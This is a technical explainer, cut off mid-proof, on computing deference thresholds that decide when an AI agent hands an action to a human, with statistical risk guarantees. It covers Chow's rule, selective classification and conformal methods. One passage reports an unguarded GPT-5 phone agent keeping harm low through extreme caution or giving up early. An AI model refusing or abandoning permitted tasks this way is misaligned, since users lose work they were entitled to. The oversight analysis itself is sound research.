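# Setting deference thresholds with statistical risk guarantees

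## What a deference threshold is and what a guarantee about it can mean

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on other systems as well as producing text. It might tap buttons on a phone, send messages, edit files or move money. Some of its actions will be wrong, but checking every one would take a person about as much work as doing the task by hand. The usual compromise is to compute a score before each action, which should be higher when the action is riskier, and compare it with a cut-off called the deference threshold. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system *accepts* the action and the agent carries it out. If the score is above it, the system *defers*, which means the agent stops and hands the case to a human or to a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.

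The idea is decades older than agents. C. K. Chow published a reject rule for character-reading machines in 1957, and much of the theory comes from selective classification, where deferring is called "rejecting" or "abstaining". *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to agents that operate a mobile phone. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing. A separate model, the Guardian, takes in the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Actions with scores up to the threshold go ahead, and the rest go to another model, which can abort, ask the user to confirm, or prompt the agent to reconsider.

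A developer could pick a threshold such as 0.5 because it looks sensible. Methods with a statistical guarantee instead compute the threshold from data. The user sets a risk budget, written alpha, which is the highest error rate they will tolerate, and the procedure finds a threshold that keeps the error rate within that budget. The strength of the guarantee depends on which error rate the procedure controls and on what it means to keep that rate within the budget.

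### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the scores sort them into four bands.

| Band | Actions | Share wrong | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (lowest scores) | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| B | 250 | 6% | 15 |
| C | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| D (highest scores) | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.6% | 66 |

The threshold can sit at the top of any band, or below all of them.

| Bands accepted | Actions accepted | Wrong among them | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Overall risk |
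|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1,000 | 66 | 100% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| A, B, C | 950 | 41 | 95% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| A, B | 850 | 21 | 85% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| A | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The acceptance rate, which the selective-classification literature calls coverage, is the share of actions the agent handles itself. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted actions, which is 41 out of 950 when the agent defers band D. Overall risk is the share of *all* proposed actions that are both accepted and wrong, which is 41 out of 1,000 in the same case. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines both, but calls the second "generalized risk" and uses "overall risk" for the risk of a classifier that never rejects anything.

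Overall risk equals selective risk times the acceptance rate, so it never exceeds selective risk, and the two are almost equal when the agent accepts nearly everything. With a budget of 4.2%, deferring only D is enough if the budget applies to overall risk, but not if it applies to selective risk.

The gap becomes serious when the agent accepts few actions. If the score were worthless, every band would have the same 6.6% error rate, and no threshold could bring the selective risk below 6.6%. The overall risk would still fall to 2.1% if the agent accepted only 318 of the 1,000 actions, because 6.6% of 318 is 21. That is the same number of accepted errors as in the A-and-B row of the table, but the accepted actions would be no safer than if the agent had accepted all 1,000.

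This confusion occurs in practice. Feng and colleagues bound the overall risk, which is the expected value of a loss that equals 1 when a proposed action is both harmful and executed, and 0 otherwise. But they describe a budget of 0.01 as meaning that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which is a statement about selective risk. If the phone agent executed only a fifth of its proposed steps, an overall risk of 1% could mean that 5% of the executed steps were harmful. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that call software tools, bounds the selective risk directly.

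The right measure depends on the purpose. Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk suits a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, because that patient wants to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. The other measure is more useful for comparing whole systems or adding up the harm across all cases.

### Deferring everything

An agent that defers every action, as in the bottom row of the table, has an overall risk of zero and so meets any budget. Its selective risk is zero divided by zero. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) leaves this ratio undefined and makes no claim about it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does the same, but counts full abstention as zero loss in the underlying calculation.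 Because an agent can meet any risk budget by doing nothing, a risk guarantee also needs a measure of usefulness. Yu and Liu's procedure certifies a minimum acceptance rate alongside the risk, and reports that the task is infeasible if no threshold satisfies both.

Real systems can also come close to the bottom row. On the harmful half of the phone benchmark that Feng and colleagues built, GPT-5 without any safeguard had a harm rate of 0.40%, compared with 4.37% for their controlled agent. But it achieved the goal in 37.5% of tasks, compared with 79.8% for the controlled agent. They attribute GPT-5's low harm rate to extreme caution or to the model giving up early.

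Less extreme rules also defer a lot of correct work. In the example, deferring C and D sends 150 actions to a human, and 105 of them were right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports a similar proportion for language models answering multiple-choice questions: under one of its methods, the ordinary model got 31.3% of the referred questions wrong and the rest right. Deferring this much correct work may be worthwhile, but you can't tell from the risk figure alone how much a rule defers.

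### From past cases to a threshold

So far the example has used the true error rates in the bands, which nobody knows in practice. The developer instead has a calibration set of past cases, kept out of the model's training, in which someone has labelled each action right or wrong. A procedure computes the threshold from these cases, and the agent applies it to new ones. Because the calibration set is a sample, its error rates can differ from the true ones by chance. If the true error rate in band D is 50%, a sample of 50 actions from that band could easily contain 21 errors or 29.

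Choosing the loosest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration set also favours thresholds that looked good by luck. Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which they could calculate this effect exactly. They took a published selection rule that already included a small safety allowance and ran it with 25 calibration cases and a target error rate of 20%. The error rate among accepted cases, averaged over calibration sets, was about 20.8%. The excess is small, but it shows that a threshold that meets the target on the calibration set may not meet it afterwards.

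An assumption called exchangeability usually connects the past cases to the new ones. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling them, old and new together, would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. A new case is then no more likely to be the worst of them than any calibration case is. Independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d. draws) are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, but each card dealt changes which cards remain.

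Even under exchangeability, a guarantee can take two quite different forms. Write R for the true error rate of the threshold that comes out of the calibration. R is itself random, because another calibration set would have produced another threshold. A *guarantee in expectation* bounds its average:

E[R] ≤ alpha.

A *high-probability guarantee* limits how often it exceeds the budget:

P(R ≤ alpha) ≥ 1 − delta,

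where delta is a small number such as 0.05 and the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set.

Suppose ten companies each collect a calibration set and compute a threshold with an error budget of 5%. Nine of them have a true error rate of 4%, and the tenth has 14%. The average is 5%, so this pattern is consistent with a guarantee in expectation. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, warn that an average guarantee does not rule out an unusual calibration set that leads to errors on nearly all future cases. A high-probability guarantee with delta at 0.05 means that, over many such companies, at most about one in twenty exceeds the budget, but it does not limit by how much.

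Averaging can also hide a high selective risk at a single company. Wang and colleagues define their target as expected accepted errors divided by expected acceptances, with both expectations taken over calibration sets as well as new cases, so a company that accepts few actions barely affects it. If nine companies each accept 850 actions with 21 errors, and a tenth accepts 50 with 25 errors, the combined error rate is 214 out of 7,700, or 2.8%, even though half of the tenth company's accepted actions are errors.

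How much this matters depends mostly on the size of the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much the true error rate varies between calibration sets for conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. With independent cases and a 10% error budget, the standard deviation is roughly 3 percentage points for 100 calibration cases and a little under 1 point for 1,000. A developer can turn the average guarantee into a high-probability one by aiming for a slightly stricter budget, and larger calibration sets require less tightening.

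The stronger guarantee also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the average version for exchangeable data but assume i.i.d. data for the high-probability version. Exchangeability is not enough there because, as with the deck of cards, there may be no stable long-run error rate for the calibration set to approximate. Someone who has seen 51 cards knows the last one, so the chance of an error on it is either 0 or 1.

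Like many papers, *TRAQ* (2023), on question answering, distinguishes a conformal guarantee, which averages over all possible calibration sets, from a "PAC" guarantee (probably approximately correct), which holds for the given set with confidence 1 − delta. Conformal risk control, the method behind the phone agent's threshold, gives the average kind, while Zhang and colleagues use the high-probability kind. A guarantee stated with a delta can still concern an average. Wang and colleagues attach a confidence of 1 − delta to an early stage of their procedure, which certifies a safe starting threshold, but the certified quantity is an average over the later calibration, and they state that it implies nothing about each individual threshold.

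### Which cases, what time, which assumptions

Two systems can both carry a "95% guarantee" but differ in ways that matter to users: which cases the error rate averages over, what period it covers, and what assumptions the guarantee depends on.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that the ordinary conformal guarantee averages over the calibration set, the new input and its outcome together. Holding the calibration set fixed leads to the high-probability guarantee. Holding the input fixed leads to *conditional risk*, the probability of error on a particular case given what the agent can observe about it. When the agent accepts bands A and B, its selective risk is 2.5%, but an accepted action from band B has a 6% chance of being wrong. The 600 easy actions in band A don't reduce the risk for a user whose action falls in band B. Zhang and colleagues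 likewise caution that their bound covers the accepted actions as a whole and not any subset, since high-loss actions can be concentrated in one subset.

The basic guarantee is about one new case, but an agent makes many decisions over time. If its overall risk is 2.1% per action, a task of 20 actions contains 0.42 accepted errors on average. An agent also reuses one threshold for thousands of decisions. If an unrepresentative calibration set makes that threshold too permissive, the risk is too high for all of them, and making more decisions does not average this out. An operator who checks the error count every day and wants to react as soon as it looks bad needs a bound that holds at all times simultaneously, which statisticians call anytime-valid.

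The guarantee depends on several assumptions, of which exchangeability is the best known. The score normally has to be final before calibration begins. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which a developer picks whichever of two models does better on the calibration set, then uses the same set for the guarantee. Reusing the set this way is enough to invalidate the guarantee. With agents, the steps within one run also depend on each other, so a misreading at step 3 can spoil steps 4 to 10. Zhang and colleagues therefore take only one step from each run for calibration, which means 40,000 usable cases require 40,000 runs. The calibration cases also have to resemble the ones the agent will meet. Feng and colleagues wrote the tasks in their phone benchmark separately from their calibration data, which is a sensible precaution against leakage but doesn't ensure that the two sets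 are exchangeable.

### What counts as an error, and who catches it

These guarantees concern errors that someone has defined and labelled. Feng and colleagues label a step as harmful using only the goal, the screen and the proposed action at that step. They deliberately exclude later outcomes so that the labels use only information the Guardian could have had. An action that looks harmless on its screen but causes damage five steps later would therefore count as safe, however tight the budget. At test time, a language model judge supplies the labels, so its mistakes directly affect the measured harm rate.

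A plain error rate also counts all errors equally. Zhang and colleagues compare two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, a search that the agent can repeat and a transfer that nobody can reverse. Both would fall in band C. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the probability of failure by an estimate of the consequences, which helps to the extent that someone can estimate them in advance.

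In the formulas for selective and overall risk, a deferred case contributes no error. Yu and Liu add a known, fixed penalty for each deferred case. Zhang and colleagues allow for imperfect checking in their simulation, where an automatic check leaves 42% of failures in place and human approval leaves 4%. They say they assumed these numbers and did not measure them, and their running tally of risk excludes the harm that remains after a check.

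The assumption matters most for the rules that look safest. Suppose the human reviewer gets 10% of deferred actions wrong in every band. Deferring C and D then leaves 36 errors, 21 by the agent and 15 by the reviewer, which is still far fewer than the 66 the agent would make alone. Deferring everything leaves 100 errors, even though the overall risk of that rule is zero by the formula used in the literature.

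## Pricing a deferral or capping the error, 1957 to 2021

Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Bad printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so the machine needed to be able to reject a character and leave it for a person to inspect. Chow's 1957 paper worked out which characters to reject, and a 1970 paper examined how many errors each rejection prevents. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Both papers assume that the designer knows the probability of each character given the signal. Nobody knows this in practice, but the assumption makes it possible to work out the best rule before asking how to estimate it from a finite sample.

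### Chow's rule

Chow's 1957 paper assigns the smallest loss to a correct reading, a larger one to a deferral and the largest to an error. The losses can differ between characters, since misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine. The simplest version uses only three losses, W_c for a correct reading, W_r for a deferral and W_e for an error.

Let r be the conditional risk of a case when the machine gives its best answer. Accepting the case costs r × W_e + (1 − r) × W_c on average, and deferring it costs W_r. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

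r > t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

On a scale where a correct decision costs 0 and an error costs 1, t is the cost of a deferral. For example, if a wrong action costs $50 to fix and a human check costs $5, t is 0.1. The calculation for each case is independent of the others, so choosing the cheaper option each time also minimises the total cost.

In the four-band example, bands A, B, C and D had error rates of 1%, 6%, 20% and 50%. If each deferral counts as 0.1 of an error, Chow's rule accepts A and B and defers C and D. The agent then makes 21 errors and defers 150 actions, for a total loss equal to 36 errors. The loss would be 46 if the agent deferred only D or accepted only A, 66 if it accepted everything, and 100 if it deferred everything.

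Reviewer mistakes are one reason to put a price on deferral. The reviewer in the earlier example got 10% of deferred actions wrong, so each deferral would lead to 0.1 errors on average, even if the reviewer's time were free.

When a classifier must choose one of n labels, the most likely label has at least a 1/n chance of being right, so the conditional risk of choosing it never exceeds 1 − 1/n. With two labels, deferring is therefore never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error. An agent's proposed action can be almost certainly wrong, so its risk has no such ceiling.

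### The slope of the error–reject curve

Chow's 1970 paper describes how errors fall as the machine rejects more. Write R for the share of cases deferred and E for the overall risk. Now lower the threshold slightly, from t to t − h. The newly deferred cases all have conditional risks between t − h and t, so each of them would have been wrong with probability of about t. Deferring an extra share dR of the cases therefore removes about t × dR of error, and in the limit

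dE/dR = −t.

If an agent starts by accepting everything, deferring band D removes 25 errors for 50 deferrals, or 0.5 per deferral. Deferring C removes 0.2 per deferral, B removes 0.06 and A removes 0.01. The curve gets flatter as the agent defers more. Chow thought this matched practical experience, in which removing the last errors generally takes excessive rejection. A designer who prices a deferral at 0.1 errors should defer only D and C, because deferring B or A removes fewer errors per deferral than that.

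Chow also showed that E is at most t times the acceptance rate, so the selective risk (E divided by the acceptance rate) of an agent that follows Chow's rule is never higher than its threshold t. It is usually much lower, because most accepted cases are safer than the borderline ones. In the example, it is 2.5% at t = 0.1.

Each slice of deferrals removes a known amount of error, so a designer can add up the slices and obtain the error rate from the rejection curve alone, without labelling any cases. Chow recommended this method because people have to inspect cases to find errors, whereas the machine can count its own rejects. But the method depends on accurate probabilities. Fukunaga and Kessell tested it in 1972, in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, on normal distributions with estimated parameters, and found that it underestimated the actual error. An overconfident model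 also produces an optimistic rejection curve, so labelled cases are hard to avoid.

### When nobody can name the price

Chow's rule requires users to set the cost of a deferral relative to the cost of an error, and many can't. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out that errors and deferrals may be measured in different physical units. A hospital might know how many minutes a radiologist spends on a scan but not how many minutes a missed tumour is worth. Guan (2019) likewise says costs are difficult to obtain or estimate in practice.

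*Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) starts with prices. Its method takes a classifier that ranks cases from least to most likely positive and places two cut-offs on the ranking. Cases above both are labelled positive, cases below both are labelled negative, and those in between go to a human or a more expensive classifier. The price of a deferral can depend on the true class of the case. In simulations, the prices had a large effect on how many cases the classifier deferred, which is a drawback because someone has to guess the prices.

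Pietraszek therefore offered two alternatives that do not require a cost for deferrals. The first caps the average cost of errors per classified case and defers as few cases as possible. If all errors cost the same, this average is the selective risk. Pietraszek suggested this approach for a medical test that has to meet a required error cost. The second caps the share of deferred cases and minimises the cost of errors among the rest. This suits an operator with limited staff. If c cases arrive in a given period and the staff can process m of them in that time, the cap on deferrals is m/c.

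The cap on deferrals had a precedent in 1957, when Chow derived the rule with the fewest errors for a fixed rejection rate. He also noted that this rule coincides with the one that assigns a loss to each deferral, for a suitable choice of losses. Researchers took longer to connect the cap on selective risk to Chow's rule.

### One form of solution for three problems

In *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019), Franc and Prusa proved that pricing deferrals and capping risk lead to the same class of optimal rules. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), which they wrote with Vaclav Voracek, extended the proof to the problem of capping deferrals by setting a minimum acceptance rate.

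| Problem | Name in the literature | The user supplies | The rule should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced | Cost-based | The price of a deferral | Minimise the cost of errors and deferrals together |
| Risk-capped | Bounded-improvement | The highest tolerable selective risk | Accept as many cases as possible |
| Acceptance-capped | Bounded-abstention | The lowest tolerable acceptance rate | Minimise the selective risk |

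All three have an optimal rule of this form: accept every case whose conditional risk is below a threshold, defer every case above it, and accept cases exactly at the threshold with some fixed probability. (Equation 11 of the 2019 paper has a misprint in its last case. The condition for certain deferral should be that the risk is greater than the threshold, as it is in the 2023 paper.)

The proof for the risk cap begins by rewriting the cap. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting case x, r(x) its conditional risk and a(x) the probability that the rule accepts it. A selective risk of at most alpha means that

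sum of p(x) a(x) r(x) ≤ alpha × sum of p(x) a(x),

which rearranges to

sum of p(x) a(x) (r(x) − alpha) ≤ 0.

An accepted case with a risk below alpha adds a negative amount to this sum, which lets the rule accept some cases with a risk above alpha. The goal is to accept as many cases as possible, and each counts equally, whatever its risk. Suppose a rule accepts one case and defers a safer one that is equally common. Swapping them leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and makes the sum smaller, so the rule can accept more cases. The best rule therefore accepts cases from safest to riskiest until the sum reaches zero. If it can't accept the whole next group of equally risky cases, it accepts a random fraction of them.

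The same swap works when deferrals are capped, because it lowers the selective risk at a fixed acceptance rate. It also works for a cap on overall risk, such as the phone agent's, although the available margin is different.

The three problems differ in how they treat cases whose risk equals the threshold. When deferral has a price, the expected loss is the same whether the agent accepts such a case or defers it, so it doesn't need to randomise. With a cap, the cap determines what fraction of these cases to accept. Chow gave an example in 1970 with two classes whose signals overlap completely over part of their range. Any threshold then either defers nothing and gets an eighth of all cases wrong, or defers three eighths of the cases and makes no errors. To achieve error and deferral rates between these two, the agent has to choose at random which cases in the overlap to defer.

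Franc and Prusa expect randomisation to matter little in practice, since few cases usually have scores exactly at the threshold. That seems right for a continuous score, but not for one that takes only a few values, such as how many times out of five a model gives the same answer.

The boundary probably also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) write in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the optimal solution under a risk cap is not necessarily Chow's rule. They define Chow's rule as deferring all ties, so their version can't accept just part of a tied band.

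### What a 5% cap accepts

Suppose the owner of the four-band agent can't price a deferral and asks for a selective risk of at most 5%. A band uses up room under the cap if its error rate is above 5% and frees room if its rate is below 5%, in proportion to the difference.

| Band | Actions | Error rate minus cap | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | −4 points | −24 | −24 |
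| B | 250 | +1 point | +2.5 | −21.5 |
| C | 100 | +15 points | +15 | −6.5 |
| D | 50 | +45 points | +22.5 | +16 |

A, B and C fit under the cap with 6.5 to spare. Accepting all of D would use 22.5, so the optimal rule accepts 6.5/22.5 of it, or about 14 of the 50 actions. In total, the agent accepts about 964 actions and gets 48 (5%) wrong.

So an owner who asked for an error rate of 5% gets an agent that carries out 14 actions that each have a 50% chance of being wrong. This is statistically valid because the cap applies to the average error rate. The 600 safe actions in band A lower that average, which lets the rule accept as many riskier actions as the cap allows. If the owner had meant that *no* accepted action should have more than a 5% chance of being wrong, the agent could have accepted only those 600, because only band A has an error rate below 5%.

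By the equivalence theorem, the owner has implicitly treated a deferral as half as bad as an error, because the threshold is at band D's risk. If a deferral is really only a tenth as bad as an error, the capped rule is a poor choice. Compared with Chow's rule at that ratio, it makes about 114 fewer deferrals and about 27 more errors, so the total loss, measured in errors, rises from 36 to about 52.

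A small change in the cap can also change the implied price a lot. At a cap of 2%, the rule accepts A and 150 of the actions in B, which implies a price of 0.06. At 3% or 4%, it accepts part of C and the price is 0.2. At 5%, the price rises to 0.5. The 2% cap is arguably too strict if the reviewer gets 10% of deferred actions wrong, because the agent then defers actions on which it is more reliable than the reviewer.

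The mix of actions also affects which ones the optimal rule defers. Suppose the agent takes on another 600 easy actions like those in band A. It could then accept all 1,600 actions with 72 errors, a selective risk of 4.5%, so the optimal rule would no longer defer any actions in D, even though those actions have not changed. Chow's rule at a price of 0.1 would still defer every action in D.

In the extreme case, an agent has 1,000 actions that are certainly right and 60 that are certainly wrong, and it can tell which is which. A rule that maximises acceptance under a 5% error cap would still carry out 52 of the wrong ones. No sensible person would want this result, which arises because the objective counts every accepted action as useful, including the ones that fail.

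### Choosing between a price and a cap

These examples favour pricing a deferral wherever someone can name even a rough price. In the four-band example, any price between 0.06 and 0.2 leads to the same decisions, partly because there are only four bands. Pietraszek's experience suggests that real classifiers can be more sensitive to the price, particularly when many cases have risks close to the threshold.

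Pricing also works easily when deferral costs vary. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, state Chow's rule with a separate deferral cost for each case, so the threshold varies too. A check that interrupts someone at night could have a higher cost than one during office hours. They extend the idea to models that predict a number. When the loss is the squared error, the best rule is to defer if the variance of the true value, given the input, exceeds the deferral cost. They argue that in many real situations a cost is easier to provide than a rejection rate. Guan takes the opposite view, probably with different users in mind. A company that pays its reviewers by the hour knows roughly what a check costs and may also know what a wrong order costs, but it is hard to put a cost on a missed tumour.

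Errors can also differ in how much damage they do. The equivalence theorem allows any non-negative loss, with r(x) as the expected loss instead of the probability of error. If a wrong search has a loss of 1 and a wrong irreversible transfer has a loss of 50, a 20% chance of error gives them expected losses of 0.2 and 10. At any deferral price between 0.2 and 10, the system runs the search and defers the transfer. A cap also works with these losses, but it then limits the average loss per accepted action instead of an error rate that a customer would recognise.

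A cap on selective risk is attractive because outsiders can understand and check it. A regulator can ask for at most 5% errors among accepted actions, and an auditor can count them. Chow's rule, which prices deferrals instead, keeps the same threshold when the agent's work gets harder, so the selective risk rises, although never above that threshold.

A cap on deferrals makes most sense when the limit is physical. If the staff can check only 80 of the 1,000 actions, the best rule defers all of D and 30 actions from C, and the implied price of 0.2 is the value of one more check. An operator could compare that value with the cost of hiring another reviewer.

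The owner could also combine a price with a cap. They would refuse any action whose risk exceeds a price they are willing to defend, and lower the threshold further only if the remaining actions still exceed the cap. With a price of 0.1 and a cap of 5%, the agent would accept only A and B, even though the cap leaves room for more. The agent accepts less this way, but it no longer needs the coin flips.

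### What the score has to get right

All of this assumes that the true conditional risk is known, but a real agent has only a score. Franc and colleagues call a score *proper* if a case with a lower conditional risk always has a lower score. Either capped problem can be solved with a proper score, even if its values mean nothing as probabilities, provided there is data from which to find the right threshold.

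Comparing scores directly with a price requires more than the correct order. Suppose each score is the square of the true risk, so that the bands score 0.0001, 0.0036, 0.04 and 0.25. The order is still correct, but at a price of 0.1 an agent using these scores accepts band C, whose true risk is 0.2, and the total cost rises from 36 to 46. The score only has to put each case on the correct side of the price, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues stress: if a deferral costs 0.2, a classifier should give any answer with more than an 80% chance of being right, whether that chance is 88% or 96%. They use this to train classifiers without estimating the probabilities, because such estimates can be unreliable, especially from very flexible models.

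If the score ranks actions in the wrong order, neither approach finds the best rule. Suppose it swaps C and D, so that actions with a 50% error rate look safer than those with a 20% error rate. A developer who knows the true error rate at each threshold can still meet the 5% cap, but the agent then accepts about 48 of the 50 actions in D and none in C, and its total falls from 964 accepted actions to 898. With a worse score, there might be no threshold that meets the cap. With a price, there is no error limit to check against, so a wrong order leads to higher costs that may go unnoticed.

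Errors in the order often follow a pattern. For example, a model may be overconfident about one class but not others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If an agent's score tends to underestimate the risk of deleting files, for example, deletions could have a stricter threshold than sending messages.

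## Thresholds computed from a finite sample, 2010 to 2026

The optimal rules of Chow, Franc and Prusa require the true error rate of every group of cases. A developer with 1,000 labelled cases knows only how many errors each threshold would have let through among them. El-Yaniv and Wiener laid the groundwork for learning from a sample when to defer in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), which covers the special case of labels without noise.

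Methods since 2017 usually take a trained model and its score as given and choose only the threshold. They assume nothing about the quality of the score, because the guarantee depends on counted errors rather than the model's own probabilities.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, cap the selective risk with a high-probability guarantee. Their procedure starts from a bound for one fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts m calibration cases and k of them are wrong. If the true selective risk were b, the number of errors would follow a binomial distribution:

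P(at most k errors) = sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j).

This probability falls as b rises. The value of b at which it equals delta is an upper bound on the true risk, because if the risk were any higher, the probability of so few errors would be below delta. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that no tighter bound is possible for a single threshold.

To find a threshold, the procedure then sorts the calibration cases by score and tries the middle score. If the upper bound is below the cap, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. With 1,000 cases this takes ten steps. Each of the ten bounds could fail, so the procedure computes each one with delta divided by ten. The probability that at least one fails is then at most the sum of the ten, which is delta.

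Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 actions matches the four-band table exactly, and the owner wants a selective risk of at most 5% with delta set to 5%.

| Bands accepted | Errors | Observed selective risk | Upper bound at delta/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 600 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| A, B | 21 of 850 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| A, B, C | 41 of 950 | 4.3% | 6.3% |

The search selects A and B. An owner who knew the true error rates could have accepted 964 actions under the same cap, 114 more than an owner with only a sample.

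The published proof is a sketch and seems to have a gap. It applies the binomial bound to each threshold as if that threshold had been fixed beforehand, but the next threshold depends on the result of the previous test, so the labels influence the choice. Dividing delta by the number of thresholds the search could have visited would close the gap. The example has only four such thresholds, so dividing by ten was more than enough.

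The best-known result from 2017 is on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The network named five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if one of them was right. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 25,000 photographs, with the error rate capped at 2% and delta set to 0.001. The network, ResNet-50, answered for 59% of the test photographs and was wrong on 1.9% of those. When it had to name a single category, it answered for only 26% under the same cap.

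They used the network's highest output as the score. They also tried a score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% acceptance on the single-category task, the error rate was 10% with the first score and over 20% with the second. The procedure is valid with both, but with the second it would have to defer far more photographs to meet the same cap. With a very bad score, the search can end on a threshold whose bound is above the cap, so the user has to check the reported bound.

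### Prediction sets and monotone losses

Another line of work started with conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. In split conformal prediction, the developer computes a score for each of n calibration cases, which measures how badly the true answer fits the model's output. The developer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up. With 999 cases and an alpha of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new case, the method outputs every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

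The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, the true answer's score on the new case is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks among the old and new scores, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. The method outputs a set of answers and doesn't decide whether to defer, but researchers later applied the same reasoning to deferral.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from missing the right answer to any loss that never increases as the prediction set grows. In its medical example, the loss is 100 for leaving a stroke out of the set of diagnoses and 0.1 for leaving out "normal".

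The method also works for deferral if a strictness setting, lambda, replaces the set's size. Raising lambda lowers the deference threshold, so the agent defers more. The loss is 1 for an accepted error and 0 otherwise, and its average is the overall risk. Raising lambda can turn an accepted error into a deferral but never the reverse, so the loss of each case never rises with lambda, a property called monotonicity.

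For each setting, Bates and colleagues compute an upper bound on the risk that holds with probability 1 − delta. They then pick the loosest setting for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter setting, is below alpha. The procedure compares many settings but doesn't need to divide delta among them. If the true risk is exactly alpha at some setting, only looser settings are unsafe. The procedure can choose one of them only if the bound at the borderline setting is below alpha, and therefore below the true risk there. This happens with probability at most delta.

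The type of bound makes a large difference. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives the observed risk plus

√(log(1/delta) / 2n),

which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and a delta of 5%. With a 5% cap on overall risk in the four-band example, only band A passes, at 0.6% + 3.9%. The exact binomial bound is 3.0% for A and B together, so the agent can accept another 250 actions from the same data. With C included it is 5.3%, which is too high. Bates and colleagues present the simple Hoeffding bound only as an illustration and recommend the exact binomial one whenever the loss is 0 or 1.

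### Testing each threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the monotonicity requirement by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, then tests for each one the hypothesis that its risk exceeds alpha. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were equal to alpha, and the developer certifies the threshold as safe if the p-value is small enough.

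When many thresholds are tested, an unsafe one is more likely to pass by luck. The simplest correction requires a p-value below delta divided by the number of thresholds. Fixed sequence testing instead tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, normally from strict to loose. Each test uses the full delta, and testing stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most delta. This bound holds even if the risk goes up and down between thresholds.

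In the four-band example with a 5% cap on selective risk, band A passes easily, and so do A and B together. With C included, the p-value is about 0.19, meaning that an agent with a true error rate of 5% would make 41 or fewer errors in 950 actions about 19% of the time. That p-value is too high to pass, so testing stops and the agent accepts only A and B.

Once the procedure has certified several thresholds, the developer can choose any of them, even using the same data that certified them. *Learn then Test* can also enforce several limits at once, such as a maximum error rate and a minimum acceptance rate. To be certified, a threshold then needs a small p-value for every limit.

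### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give up the high-probability guarantee for one in expectation, which needs a much smaller correction. Write B for the largest possible loss and R(lambda) for the average loss on the n calibration cases. The method picks the loosest setting for which

n/(n + 1) × R(lambda) + B/(n + 1) ≤ alpha.

If the loss is 1 for an accepted error and 0 otherwise, this becomes

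(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

The rule treats the new case as one more accepted error. With 999 calibration cases and a 2% budget, total accepted errors can be at most 20, so the threshold may accept at most 19 errors among the calibration cases.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, turn this into a simple procedure. They sort the scores of the wrong calibration cases from lowest to highest and accept only cases that score below the 20th. If there are fewer than 20 wrong cases, they accept everything.

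The proof for this example goes as follows.

1. Put the 999 calibration cases and the new case into one pool of 1,000. Imagine someone who knows all the labels and picks the loosest threshold that lets through at most 20 errors in the pool.
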